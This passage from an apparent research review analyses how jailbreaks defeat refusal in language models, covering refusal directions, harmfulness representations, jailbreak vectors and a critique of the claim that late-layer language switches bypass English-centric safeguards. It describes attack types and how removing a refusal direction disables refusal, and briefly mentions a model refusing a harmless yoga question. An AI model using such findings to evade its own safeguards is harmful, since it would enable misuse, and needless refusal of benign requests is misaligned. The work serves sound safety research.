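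Those scores are respectable, but a simple check for refusal keywords reached 0.75. Pooling also inflates the scores, because some combinations of model and attack had both higher success rates and higher margins. This improves the ranking even if the margin can't separate outcomes within a combination. The AUC for the first five tokens averaged 0.72 over the 12 combinations. For Llama it ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, although the 0.96 is based on only five successful attacks. For Qwen it was 0.52, 0.55 and 0.63, which is close to guessing.

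Qwen was also the exception when Park and colleagues compared the margin with the model's hidden states. They calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and tracked how far the hidden states pointed along it during each reply. The margin should shift towards refusal words as the hidden states move towards refusal. In Llama, the correlations were 0.70 to 0.79 in the expected direction. In Qwen, they were in the opposite direction for two of the three attacks, at 0.33 and 0.17. The margin's link with success in Qwen was weak, but it was not reversed.

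Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limits of a fixed list of words. The direction could also be partly responsible. They note that it may represent both whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses, and the two needn't change together during a reply.

The sign of their margin may also be misleading. Just before the first token, the average margin favored compliance in all 12 combinations, including the two in which 95% of the attacks failed. Averaging ten logits per list could produce this, as in the example with "Sorry". Harmless requests in the same format had even higher margins in every combination, so comparing them with the attacks is still informative.

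The same caution applies to a safeguard built from the measure. It stopped a reply if refusal words had not overtaken compliance words within five tokens, and it cut the success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never stopped an answer to a plain harmless question. Taken literally, this means refusal words also overtook compliance words early in all of those answers, so crossing zero can't be a reliable sign of refusal. The safeguard did stop replies to 46% of harmless requests that had the format of an attack.

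### Entropy in the middle layers

Measuring entropy does not require a word list. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to measure entropy at every token of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They did this at eight depths in each of three models and looked for a trend across the prompt.

Their best measure was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma. Where the typical direction is down, a prompt with readings of 9, 7, 8, 5 and 4 bits scores 0.75, because entropy falls on three of the four steps.

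The table gives the average AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts with this measure, about 69% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The values in the second column are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts there usually looked more "harmful" than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful. Prompt length and subject could contribute, and the researchers leave comparisons with those simpler measures to future work.

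They also report that the signal is strongest between about 50% and 85% of a model's depth and weaker at the last layer. The AUC for a related measure, a rank correlation between entropy and position, fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen. The lens formula they give omits the final normalisation, which makes these comparisons between layers less reliable.

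These results aren't evidence that refusal happens in the middle layers. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether any model refused, and the Llama and Gemma versions they tested are base models, which haven't been trained to refuse. A confident "Sorry" and an equally confident "Sure" also have the same entropy, so detecting a refusal still requires looking at the words.

### What a word list misses

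Any list of refusal words will miss some refusals. Yeo and colleagues point out that a reply can lack the usual phrases without being a successful jailbreak, so they used a judge model to measure harm. Lee and colleagues used 16 English expressions to detect refusals in their multiple-choice tests, so a refusal in other words would have counted as a wrong answer. A list can also wrongly count harmful answers as refusals. Park and colleagues' list includes "illegal" and "dangerous", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

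The wording of replies also changes with the attack. When Park and colleagues counted the words from their lists in finished replies to the fictional frame, the count predicted success no better than chance. They then built new lists from words that were unusually common in successful or unsuccessful replies, and the AUC rose to 0.97. But the new "refusal" words included "cooking" and "solar" because the unsuccessful group contained harmless answers, so the lists partly identify the subject of a reply. When Park and colleagues applied the lists to other attacks or models, the AUC dropped to about 0.65.

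Refusal words are even harder to interpret when the language changes. Suppose a model refuses a request in French, and the lens shows "cannot" at layer 24 and "Je", the French for "I", at layer 32. If we searched for a list of English refusal words, the refusal would seem to disappear in the last layers, at the same depth where French words replace English ones. Yet the model has refused, so a decline in English refusal words can't show that a late language switch bypassed a safeguard.

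Park and colleagues tested only English lists, though they note that the same calculation could use lists for other languages. Translating "Sorry" and "cannot" would not be enough to make such a list, because "Je" opens French answers as well as French refusals, and the first token of a refusal in a low-resource language may be only a fragment of a word. A usable Yorùbá list would have to start from refusals that a model wrote in Yorùbá and that a Yorùbá speaker confirmed as refusals.

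## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Many researchers measure refusal with a direction in hidden-state space instead of a word list, because the direction doesn't depend on how a model words its refusals. But Park and colleagues point out that such a direction may represent the harmfulness of a request as well as the refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the same difference of averages that Aziz and colleagues later used, over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. With $H$ for the harmful instructions and $B$ for the harmless ones, the direction at layer $l$ and position $i$ is

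$$r_i^{\,l} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h_i^{\,l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h_i^{\,l}(x)$$

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is (2, 0). The second number is the same in both averages, so whatever it measures cancels out.

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and at each of the template tokens, the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the user's text and the reply. They tested the resulting candidates on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least.

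Removing the chosen direction at every layer and position made the models answer harmful instructions that they had refused, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The direction is therefore a cause of refusal in these models, though there may be others.

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, but less similar to those for refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Adding any of these directions led to much the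 same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while removing one left other components of refusal in place.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose one number in the hidden state records harm and another records the decision to refuse. The average is then (1, 1) for harmful instructions and (0, 0) for harmless ones, so the difference between the averages combines harm and refusal. Separating them requires harmful instructions that the model answers, (1, 0), and harmless ones that it refuses, (0, 1).

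Some researchers instead compare refused requests with answered ones, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). This definition matches the behavior more closely, but harm and refusal still overlap if most of the refused requests are harmful.

### Two positions, two directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mismatched cases to study Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models of seven or eight billion parameters. For example, Llama-3 refused a harmless request about how to "strangle options", a financial strategy.

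They read the hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last template token. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, but the template tokens seem to matter for refusal. Without them, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2.

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues computed one average hidden state for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then measured which average a mismatched case was closer to:

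$$s^{\,l} = \cos\big(h^{\,l},\, \mu^{\,l}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{\,l},\, \mu^{\,l}_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

In the hidden states at the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last template token, the hidden states instead grouped by whether the model refused.

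Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Both could still cause refusals. When added to harmless requests in Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

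To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognising harm wouldn't lead to a refusal. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

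The harmfulness direction makes models refuse ordinary requests, so it is unlikely that it simply promotes agreeable words such as "Certainly". The refusal direction, however, seems to act on the wording. Subtracting this direction while the model judged a harmless request tended to produce "Certainly", which would make no sense if the subtraction had changed the judgment of harm.

### What each kind of failure would look like

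If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a jailbreak can succeed in two ways. The model may not recognise the request as harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. The late-layer explanation of jailbreaks can apply only to the second case, because the last layers can't bypass a safeguard that was never active.

If the model doesn't recognise the harm, the logit lens at the last position should show much the same words as for a harmless request, with "Sure" or "Here" in the middle layers and no refusal words in any layer. If the model recognises the harm but never prepares a refusal, the readings at that position could be exactly the same, because the information about harm may be at the instruction token. We would expect refusal words to appear in the middle layers, and later to decline, only if the model prepares a refusal that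 then fails.

Refusal words in the middle layers are therefore some evidence that the model recognised the harm. If there are none, we can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't decide to refuse. Applying the lens to the last instruction token might not help, because the next token there is always a template marker and the harmfulness direction need not resemble any word. A researcher would have to measure that direction itself.

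### How far jailbreaks hide harm

Zhao and colleagues measured this for successful jailbreaks. They averaged $s^{\,l}$ over all layers at the last instruction token and counted a request as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that still counted as harmful.

| Model | Optimized string of text | Persuasive rewording | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|---|
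| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Optimized strings almost never hid the harm from the model, while persuasive rewording often did. The effect of prompt templates depended on the model. The exact percentages depend on using zero as the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues say may not be the best choice. Even so, models seem to fail in both ways, sometimes not recognising harm and sometimes recognising it but not refusing.

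In an earlier experiment, Arditi and colleagues added an optimized string to 128 harmful instructions for a small Qwen model. The string reduced the hidden states' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also attended less to the instruction and more to the string. The string probably interfered with the step from recognising harm to refusing. The experiment alone could also mean that the string hid the harm from the model, but Zhao and colleagues found that models still recognise harm under similar attacks.

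Fine-tuning also seems to leave the recognition of harm intact. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness measure hardly changed, and they report similar results for their refusal measure. Upadhayay and Behzadan's claim also concerns fine-tuned models, but this experiment can't rule out a failure in the last layers, because an average over all layers can hide a change there. If $s^{\,l}$ is 0.30 in all 32 layers and fine-tuning lowers it to −0.30 in the last three, the average only falls to 0.24.

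Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested a wider range of attacks, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts across seven models. To get a harmfulness direction, they compared each harmful request with a harmless version that kept most of its words and sentence structure. This reduces the risk that the direction reflects a difference in topic or style.

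In most of the models, effective jailbreaks made the hidden state at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction, but the size of the reduction didn't predict success. Asking for the answer as a poem was among the attacks that reduced the similarity most, yet it worked only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack reduced it comparatively little in Qwen 14B and succeeded over 96% of the time.

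These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models still register harm under many attacks. But a jailbreak can lower the harmfulness measure without reducing it to the level of a harmless request. The two groups also define their directions differently. Ball and colleagues were concerned that the end of the instruction might already encode the decision to refuse, so they repeated the analysis with hidden states averaged over the whole instruction. They reached similar conclusions, although the reductions were generally smaller.

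They also tested whether the jailbreaks work by hiding harm. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in the hidden state when they applied the jailbreak to a request. Subtracting this vector from successful attacks of the same and other types stopped nearly all of them. They then removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, with a random vector of the same length for comparison.

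| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Much of the vectors' effect depended on the harmfulness direction in the Vicuna and Qwen models, but almost none did in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that hiding harm is a central mechanism in nearly all the models they tested, but not the only one. The remaining effect may also be partly due to hiding harm, because a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm.

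The control was a vector for translating requests into Italian, which hadn't worked as a jailbreak. This vector was much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those were to one another. So, at least for a high-resource language, changing the language of a request isn't enough to produce the shift that these jailbreaks share.

### Components that favor compliance or refusal

The logit lens can also help identify which parts of the network push a reply towards compliance or refusal. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, to study seven jailbreak methods on five models. The methods belonged to five classes: optimized strings, evolutionary search, demonstration-based templates, rule-based rewriting, and refinement by several models. The results below come from its successor, *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang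 and colleagues), which tested Llama-2 and Vicuna in two sizes each, and Llama-3-8B.

Probes trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts at the last token approached 99% accuracy from about layer 10 onwards in Llama-2-7B. For two of the three types of probe, applying the logit lens to the learned directions gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. The third type gave mostly unrelated fragments.

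He and colleagues interpret the probe as a measure of how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. The words "Sure" and "cannot", and the position at the end of the prompt, suggest it may be closer to a measure of refusal. So when the probe classifies a jailbreak as safe, the model may still have represented the harm at an earlier position.

Direct logit attribution was used to find the components involved, with a refusal word and a compliance word for each model. For Llama-2-7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". One attention head in layer 21 of that model contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to compliance. Direct logit attribution tends to favor late components, so the decision may still happen earlier.

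The table shows how strongly each head in Llama-2-7B responded. A value of 1 is the compliance head's response to harmless prompts or the refusal head's response to harmful ones. Where a class includes two methods, the table gives both values.

| Prompt | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Demonstration-based template | 1.00 | 0.10 |
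| Rule-based rewriting | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.38, 0.48 |
| Optimized string | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Refinement by several models | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.02, 0.07 | 0.76, 0.28 |

Jailbreaks tend to strengthen components that favor compliance and weaken those that favor refusal, but not every attack does both, although He et al. conclude that all of them do. In Llama-2-7B, the template and the rule-based methods fit this pattern well. But optimized strings and refinement by several models left the refusal head at full strength, and evolutionary search hardly activated the compliance head. In Vicuna 7B, the refusal head also stayed at full strength under both rule-based methods.

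The lens readings in Llama-2-7B also differed between attacks. For the template and one of the rule-based methods, they contained compliance words or words from the task, and no refusal words at any of the layers shown. In an example with an optimized string, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five tokens, and compliance words were clearly ahead in the last few layers. This resembles the late failure of refusal that Upadhayay and Behzadan propose, but it happened entirely in English.

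He and colleagues also compared the probe's results with the shift from the refusal head to the compliance head. The correlations ranged from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama-2-7B. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words for identifying the heads. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for a causal link than a correlation between two independent measures would be.

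### The smallest change that restores refusal

The same type of attack may work for different reasons on different requests. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore developed LOCA, a method that explains one successful jailbreak at a time. It searches for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse again.

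LOCA starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then patches values from the refused run into the jailbroken one, changing one direction at one token position at a time. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions. People can interpret many of these directions.

Testing every possible change would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each one. With $h_{o,i}$ for the hidden state from the refused request, $h_{j,i}$ for the matching state from the jailbreak, and $p_o$ and $p_j$ for the predictions of the first reply token, the estimate for direction $v$ is

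$$d(i,v) = \big(\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\,\text{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)\cdot v\big)\;\big((h_{o,i}-h_{j,i})\cdot v\big)$$

The first factor is the rate at which the KL divergence between the two predictions changes as the state moves along $v$. The second is how far the copy would move the state. If the rate is −2 and the distance is 0.5, the divergence should fall by about 1. LOCA makes the change expected to reduce the divergence most, recalculates all the estimates and repeats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated and actual changes in divergence had a correlation of 0.81.

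On average, LOCA needed six to eight changes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes. LOCA became reliable by layer 7 in Llama, but only from about layer 36 in Gemma-3-27B.

The token positions that mattered varied by layer. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction. At layer 7 its changes showed no strong pattern, and by layer 15 they were more concentrated on template tokens and punctuation. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the model encodes harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the template, although punctuation inside the instruction still mattered at layer 15.

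In one example, a jailbreak prompt told the model it was in a special mode with fewer restrictions. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a direction at a template token that is usually active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction associated with requests for code. At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, including one that strengthened a direction linked to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted that direction, so knowing which changes restore refusal doesn't always explain why they work.

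In the main results, a refusal also counts as restored when its first token matches that of the original refusal. This test fails if the jailbroken reply already begins with the same token, as it did in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10%) for Llama. One example started with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave the harmful answer in a second part. Another began with the Roman numeral "I", which looked the same as the start of a refusal. In such cases the first-token predictions are already so similar that LOCA has almost nothing to correct.

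He et al. tracked the refusal head in Llama-2-7B token by token through a reply that began with a refusal and then answered the request. The head was strongly active during the refusal, then weakened before the model began to answer. A lens reading at the last token of the prompt would have shown the coming refusal but not its failure, which happened only after the model had written several words.

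## The argument that a late change of language bypasses refusal

Upadhayay and Behzadan argue that refusal fails in the model's last layers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmless text in languages it didn't know, and the resulting models gave unsafe answers to many harmful requests. To explain this, they applied the logit lens to the replies and compared how strongly each layer favored English and the new language.

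According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuning enables jailbreaks "via late-layer pivots to new language tokens that bypass English-centric safeguards". These "pivots" are late language switches, not pivot languages like the English in Llama's middle layers. Elsewhere the paper claims only that unsafe replies correlate with a late switch.

### How the models behaved

Their model L1 learned Newari, a language spoken by a small population in Nepal, and L2 learned an artificial language derived from it. L4 and L5 learned the same two languages, but their training also included translations to and from English.

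In the main test, each model received 100 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its new language. Upadhayay and Behzadan translated the replies into English where necessary, and GPT-4o classified each one as safe, unsafe or neutral. The table shows how many replies GPT-4o classified as unsafe.

| Model | New language | Translations in training | Unsafe, asked in English | Unsafe, asked in new language |
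|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Newari | No | 32 | 44 |
| L4 | Newari | Yes | 44 | 49 |
| L2 | Artificial | No | 28 | 65 |
| L5 | Artificial | Yes | 42 | 67 |

All four models gave more unsafe replies in the new language. The difference was large for L2 and L5, but for L4 it was only five replies, which could easily be chance.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites the study for this behavioral result and suggests that learning a new language can interfere with earlier safety training. The table is reasonable evidence for this claim, which is much weaker than the one about the last layers. The evidence would be stronger if the study also gave the original model's score on the same requests.

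### The lens study

For the lens study, Upadhayay and Behzadan asked 51 other harmful questions, only in the new language. They recorded the hidden states for the first 100 tokens of each reply, because longer replies would have taken too much memory and 100 tokens seemed enough to show whether a model was refusing. At each of the 32 layers, they calculated one probability for English and one for the new language, averaged over those tokens. GPT-4o judged the same 100 tokens as safe or unsafe, and they plotted the averages for the two groups separately.

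| Model | Unsafe replies | Safe replies | Unsafe, lens study (%) | Unsafe, main test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 36 | 15 | 71 | 44 |
| L4 | 47 | 4 | 92 | 49 |
| L2 | 14 | 37 | 27 | 65 |
| L5 | 16 | 35 | 31 | 67 |

The probability of the new language began to rise only around layer 25, so Upadhayay and Behzadan concentrated on the layers from there on. In all four models, English had a higher probability in safe replies than in unsafe ones. It was also higher in the models trained with translations than in those trained without, in both safe and unsafe replies. Upadhayay and Behzadan report significance tests for the main test but not for these differences.

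Their argument has four steps:

1. The lens readings measure how strongly the model favors each language.
2. In unsafe replies the model switches to the new language in the last layers, while in safe replies English stays strong.
3. Refusal depends on English being dominant in those layers.
4. The late switch therefore bypasses refusal.

The conclusion follows only if English dominance helps cause refusal. If English merely tends to accompany refusal, a model could switch languages without becoming less likely to refuse.

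### What counts as English in a free reply

The late rise of the new language is credible. It begins at about the depth where other Llama models change to a non-English output language, and some of the individual readings resemble the change from "flower" to "花". Upadhayay and Behzadan plotted the top tokens at the start of each model's reply to a question about illegal drugs. In L1, the English words "drug", "illegal" and "making" appeared around layer 25, and the corresponding Newari words replaced them by the last layer.

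They warn that these plots cover only the first ten tokens and can't support conclusions. The argument therefore rests on the averaged probabilities. These are harder to interpret than the probabilities in the Llama-2 experiments that inspired them, because in those experiments Wendler and colleagues knew the correct next word for every prompt.

Upadhayay and Behzadan write that they measured the probability of the correct tokens in each language. They don't explain how they chose those tokens at each of the 100 positions, although an open-ended reply has no single correct next token.

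They may have counted every token in Latin letters as English. That would include the fragments of computer code that fill much of the plots for L2 and L5. It would also include "av", which appears in L1's plot just before the Devanagari letters it stands for, at the beginning of the word for "illegal". That token isn't English, and it resembles the latent romanisation that Saji and colleagues found in Hindi.

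They may instead have looked for an English translation of each generated token. But the ten tokens in L1's plot make up only two words and the start of a third, and most word fragments have no translation.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, shows how to make such a measurement more robust. It uses separate token lists for scripts, for languages, and for Hindi in Latin letters. It also tests how much of a measured change could come from punctuation, digits and parts of names. Upadhayay and Behzadan report no such checks. A Newari list would pose an added difficulty, because Newari shares its script and part of its vocabulary with Hindi and Nepali.

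This casts little doubt on the late rise, since a model that writes Newari must end with Newari tokens. It matters more for the English readings, because the argument depends on a difference in English between safe and unsafe replies. That difference may have little to do with English if the count includes romanised Newari or fragments of code.

### The language of the safe replies

Late language switches also occur in harmless text, so finding one in an unsafe Newari reply is not evidence that the switch bypassed a safeguard. The evidence has to come from comparing unsafe replies with safe ones, where English was stronger. An obvious reason for the stronger English would be that the model wrote some of its refusals in English.

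Suppose 40% of the safe replies are English refusals, with an average English probability of 0.9 in the last layers. The other safe replies are in Newari, with an average of 0.05. The average for all safe replies is then

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.39$$

If all the unsafe replies are in Newari, their average reading is 0.05. A plot would then show almost eight times as much English in safe replies, although safe and unsafe replies in the same language had identical readings. Even if only 10% of the safe replies were in English, the average for all safe replies would be about 0.14, nearly three times that of the unsafe ones.

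*IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks in South Asian languages, reports that models sometimes refused in English when the prompts were in Indian languages. These were mistaken refusals of harmless requests, so they don't show how often L1 would have answered a harmful request with a refusal in English. But a Llama model that learned to refuse mainly in English, and then learned Newari from harmless text, could plausibly refuse in English too.

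Upadhayay and Behzadan don't report the language of the replies in the lens study. Their printed examples are harmful answers in the new languages, so we don't know what language the models used to refuse. Without that information, we can't tell whether English in the last layers made a reply safe or appeared there only because the safe replies were in English.

Another problem is that GPT-4o's instructions defined a safe reply as one that poses no harm, which includes confused and irrelevant replies as well as refusals. A model that is poor at Newari may be less certain of the next Newari token and so give more probability to other tokens, including English ones. Its reply is also less likely to be coherent enough to cause harm. Poor Newari could therefore lead to both a higher English probability and a safe classification, even if the model never refused.

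This may matter most for the artificial language, where 37 of L2's 51 replies and 35 of L5's were safe. In the plots for these two models, the only English word related to the question in the middle layers was "pill", which appeared in L5. That could mean the models understood the question poorly, although ten tokens are too few to tell.

The classification could also be wrong by counting harmless replies as harmful. The paper gives one of L2's replies to a question about breaking into a server as an example of a harmful response, but much of that reply describes how to monitor a server and detect unauthorised access.

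A better comparison would use only replies in the new language and distinguish refusals from irrelevant or incoherent text. It would also report the first few tokens separately, because an average over 100 tokens mostly reflects the language the reply started in.

### The missing harmless baseline

The study reports no readings for harmless questions in the new language, so we don't know how much English to expect in an ordinary answer.

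Suppose L1 explains in Newari how to cook rice, and English has an average probability of 0.05 in the last layers. If the average is also 0.05 for its harmful answers in Newari, a low English probability is typical of its Newari answers, whether or not they are harmful. If the average for harmful answers is 0.01, they involve a stronger change of language than harmless ones, and that difference would need an explanation.

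This baseline wouldn't settle the question by itself, because an ordinary language switch could still disable a safeguard that depended on English. The model would switch in the same way for harmful and harmless answers, so both would have the same readings, even though the switch would bypass a safeguard only for the harmful ones.

Comparing refusals in Newari with harmful answers in Newari would be more decisive. If refusal depends on English dominating the last layers, L1 should rarely refuse in Newari, or its Newari refusals should keep more English until later in the network. If Newari refusals were common and had the same logit lens readings as the harmful answers, this would suggest that the model can switch languages completely and still refuse.

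### More English and more unsafe replies

If English in the last layers keeps a model safe, models with more of it should give fewer unsafe replies, but the translation-trained models did the opposite. English was stronger in L4 than in L1, but L4 gave 47 unsafe replies, compared with 36 for L1. English was also stronger in L5 than in L2, and L5 gave 16 unsafe replies, compared with 14 for L2.

Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge this and describe it as a trade-off between multilingual ability and safety. They suggest that translation examples let a model draw on its knowledge of English when it answers. The main test offers some support for this. They had an uncensored model score how harmful the unsafe replies were, and for English requests the average score rose from 3.62 in L1 to 5.98 in L4, and from 2.25 in L2 to 4.31 in L5. For requests in the new language, translation training made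 no significant difference to the scores.

But if English knowledge helps a model give harmful answers, English in the logit lens readings can't be a general sign of safety. The argument could still hold within each model. Translation training might raise the English probability in all of a model's replies and separately weaken refusal, while the replies with the highest English probability remain the safest. The English probability needed for refusal would then differ between models, so a researcher couldn't judge a model's safety from its English probability alone.

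The comparison within each model uses small groups of replies, especially for L4, whose safe average comes from only four. With the invented numbers used earlier, one English refusal among those four would raise their average from 0.05 to 0.26. A single reply could therefore produce the whole difference between L4's safe and unsafe readings.

The differences between models are also unreliable. L2 and L5 differed by only two unsafe replies. The difference of 11 between L1 and L4 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it shrank to five in the main test, where L4 gave 49 unsafe replies out of 100 and L1 gave 44. Upadhayay and Behzadan found no significant effect of translation training on new-language requests in that test. They later cite the lens study as evidence that the training made such attacks more successful.

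The two tests also differ on which language is more dangerous. In the main test, L2 gave unsafe replies to 65% of requests in its new language, compared with 44% for L1. In the lens study, the order was reversed, with 27% for L2 and 71% for L1. The order of L4 and L5 was also reversed.

The questions differed, so some change is to be expected. The 100-token limit may also have contributed. If ten tokens make up fewer than three words, a reply may have been cut off before 30 words, without reaching its harmful part. Some of the "safe" replies from L2 and L5 could then be the beginnings of unsafe ones, and the lens study would be comparing different stages of the same kind of reply.

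The artificial language was the more effective attack in one test and the less effective in the other. An explanation of why the switch makes these models unsafe should account for this reversal, which Upadhayay and Behzadan don't discuss.

### English answers to harmful requests

The claim that refusal depends on English in the last layers has the least direct support. Upadhayay and Behzadan offer it as a hypothesis, reasoning that developers did most of the model's safety training in English. The last layers plausibly matter, because *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found that a different multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers but produces the refusal in its late layers.

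Upadhayay and Behzadan's other evidence comes from the behavior of closed models. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a new language, it gave unsafe replies to 7 of 100 requests in English and 31 in the new language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned a new language from examples in the prompt. It gave unsafe replies to 57 requests in that language and, according to the paper's text, to none in English. The paper's table lists 100 unsafe English replies, probably because the figure is in the wrong column.

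These results suggest that the effect isn't limited to one model, though the long prompt required for Claude could also have weakened its refusals. They don't show which layers were responsible, because Upadhayay and Behzadan had no access to either model's hidden states.

Even for the Llama models, the lens study measures language but not refusal, because it counts both "Sorry" and "Sure" as English. Tracking refusal words separately might have shown whether a refusal formed in earlier layers and was then lost. The ten-token plots contain no obvious refusal words, such as "cannot", in any of the four models. This is only weak evidence against a late loss of refusal, because the plots cover a single question.

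The main test gives a stronger reason for doubt. When Upadhayay and Behzadan asked in English, the four models gave unsafe replies to between 28% and 44% of requests. The paper doesn't report the language of these replies either, but if they were in English, English tokens must have dominated the last layer without making the models refuse.

Refusal had probably weakened in English too. The original Llama 3 refused nearly all harmful instructions in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used different requests and counted refusals instead of unsafe replies. A late switch to Newari can't explain an unsafe answer in English, so at least some of the weakening must have another cause.

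The fine-tuning itself could be that cause, whatever its language. To separate the two, Upadhayay and Behzadan would have needed a model fine-tuned on similar harmless text in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) provide this control for other models in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on the same harmless material in nine languages, including English. They then tested each model with 440 harmful requests, both in English and translated into the language of its fine-tuning.

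Both Llama models complied with more of the English requests after fine-tuning in any of the nine languages, including English. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore weaken a Llama model's refusals even when it introduces no new language.

Language still made a difference. In about two-thirds of cases, the relative increase in compliance was larger when a model was fine-tuned and tested in the same non-English language than when both were done in English. One Gemma model complied with four times as many Portuguese requests after fine-tuning in Portuguese, but its compliance with English requests hardly changed after fine-tuning in English. However, the larger Llama model became more compliant in only about half of the languages when tested in the language of its fine-tuning, and the smallest Qwen model generally became less compliant.

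The models already supported all nine languages, so Hawkins and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model learns a completely new one. Newari could have an additional effect, but without a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on English text, we can't tell how many of the unsafe replies in the main test came from the new language and how many came from fine-tuning in general.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also cite a 2024 study by Poppi and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuning attack in one language weakens refusal in others and concluded that models store safety information in a form that doesn't depend on language. This conclusion helps explain why refusal would weaken in English after fine-tuning in Newari, but is hard to reconcile with a safeguard that depends on English tokens in the last layers.

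### Changing harm and language inside the model

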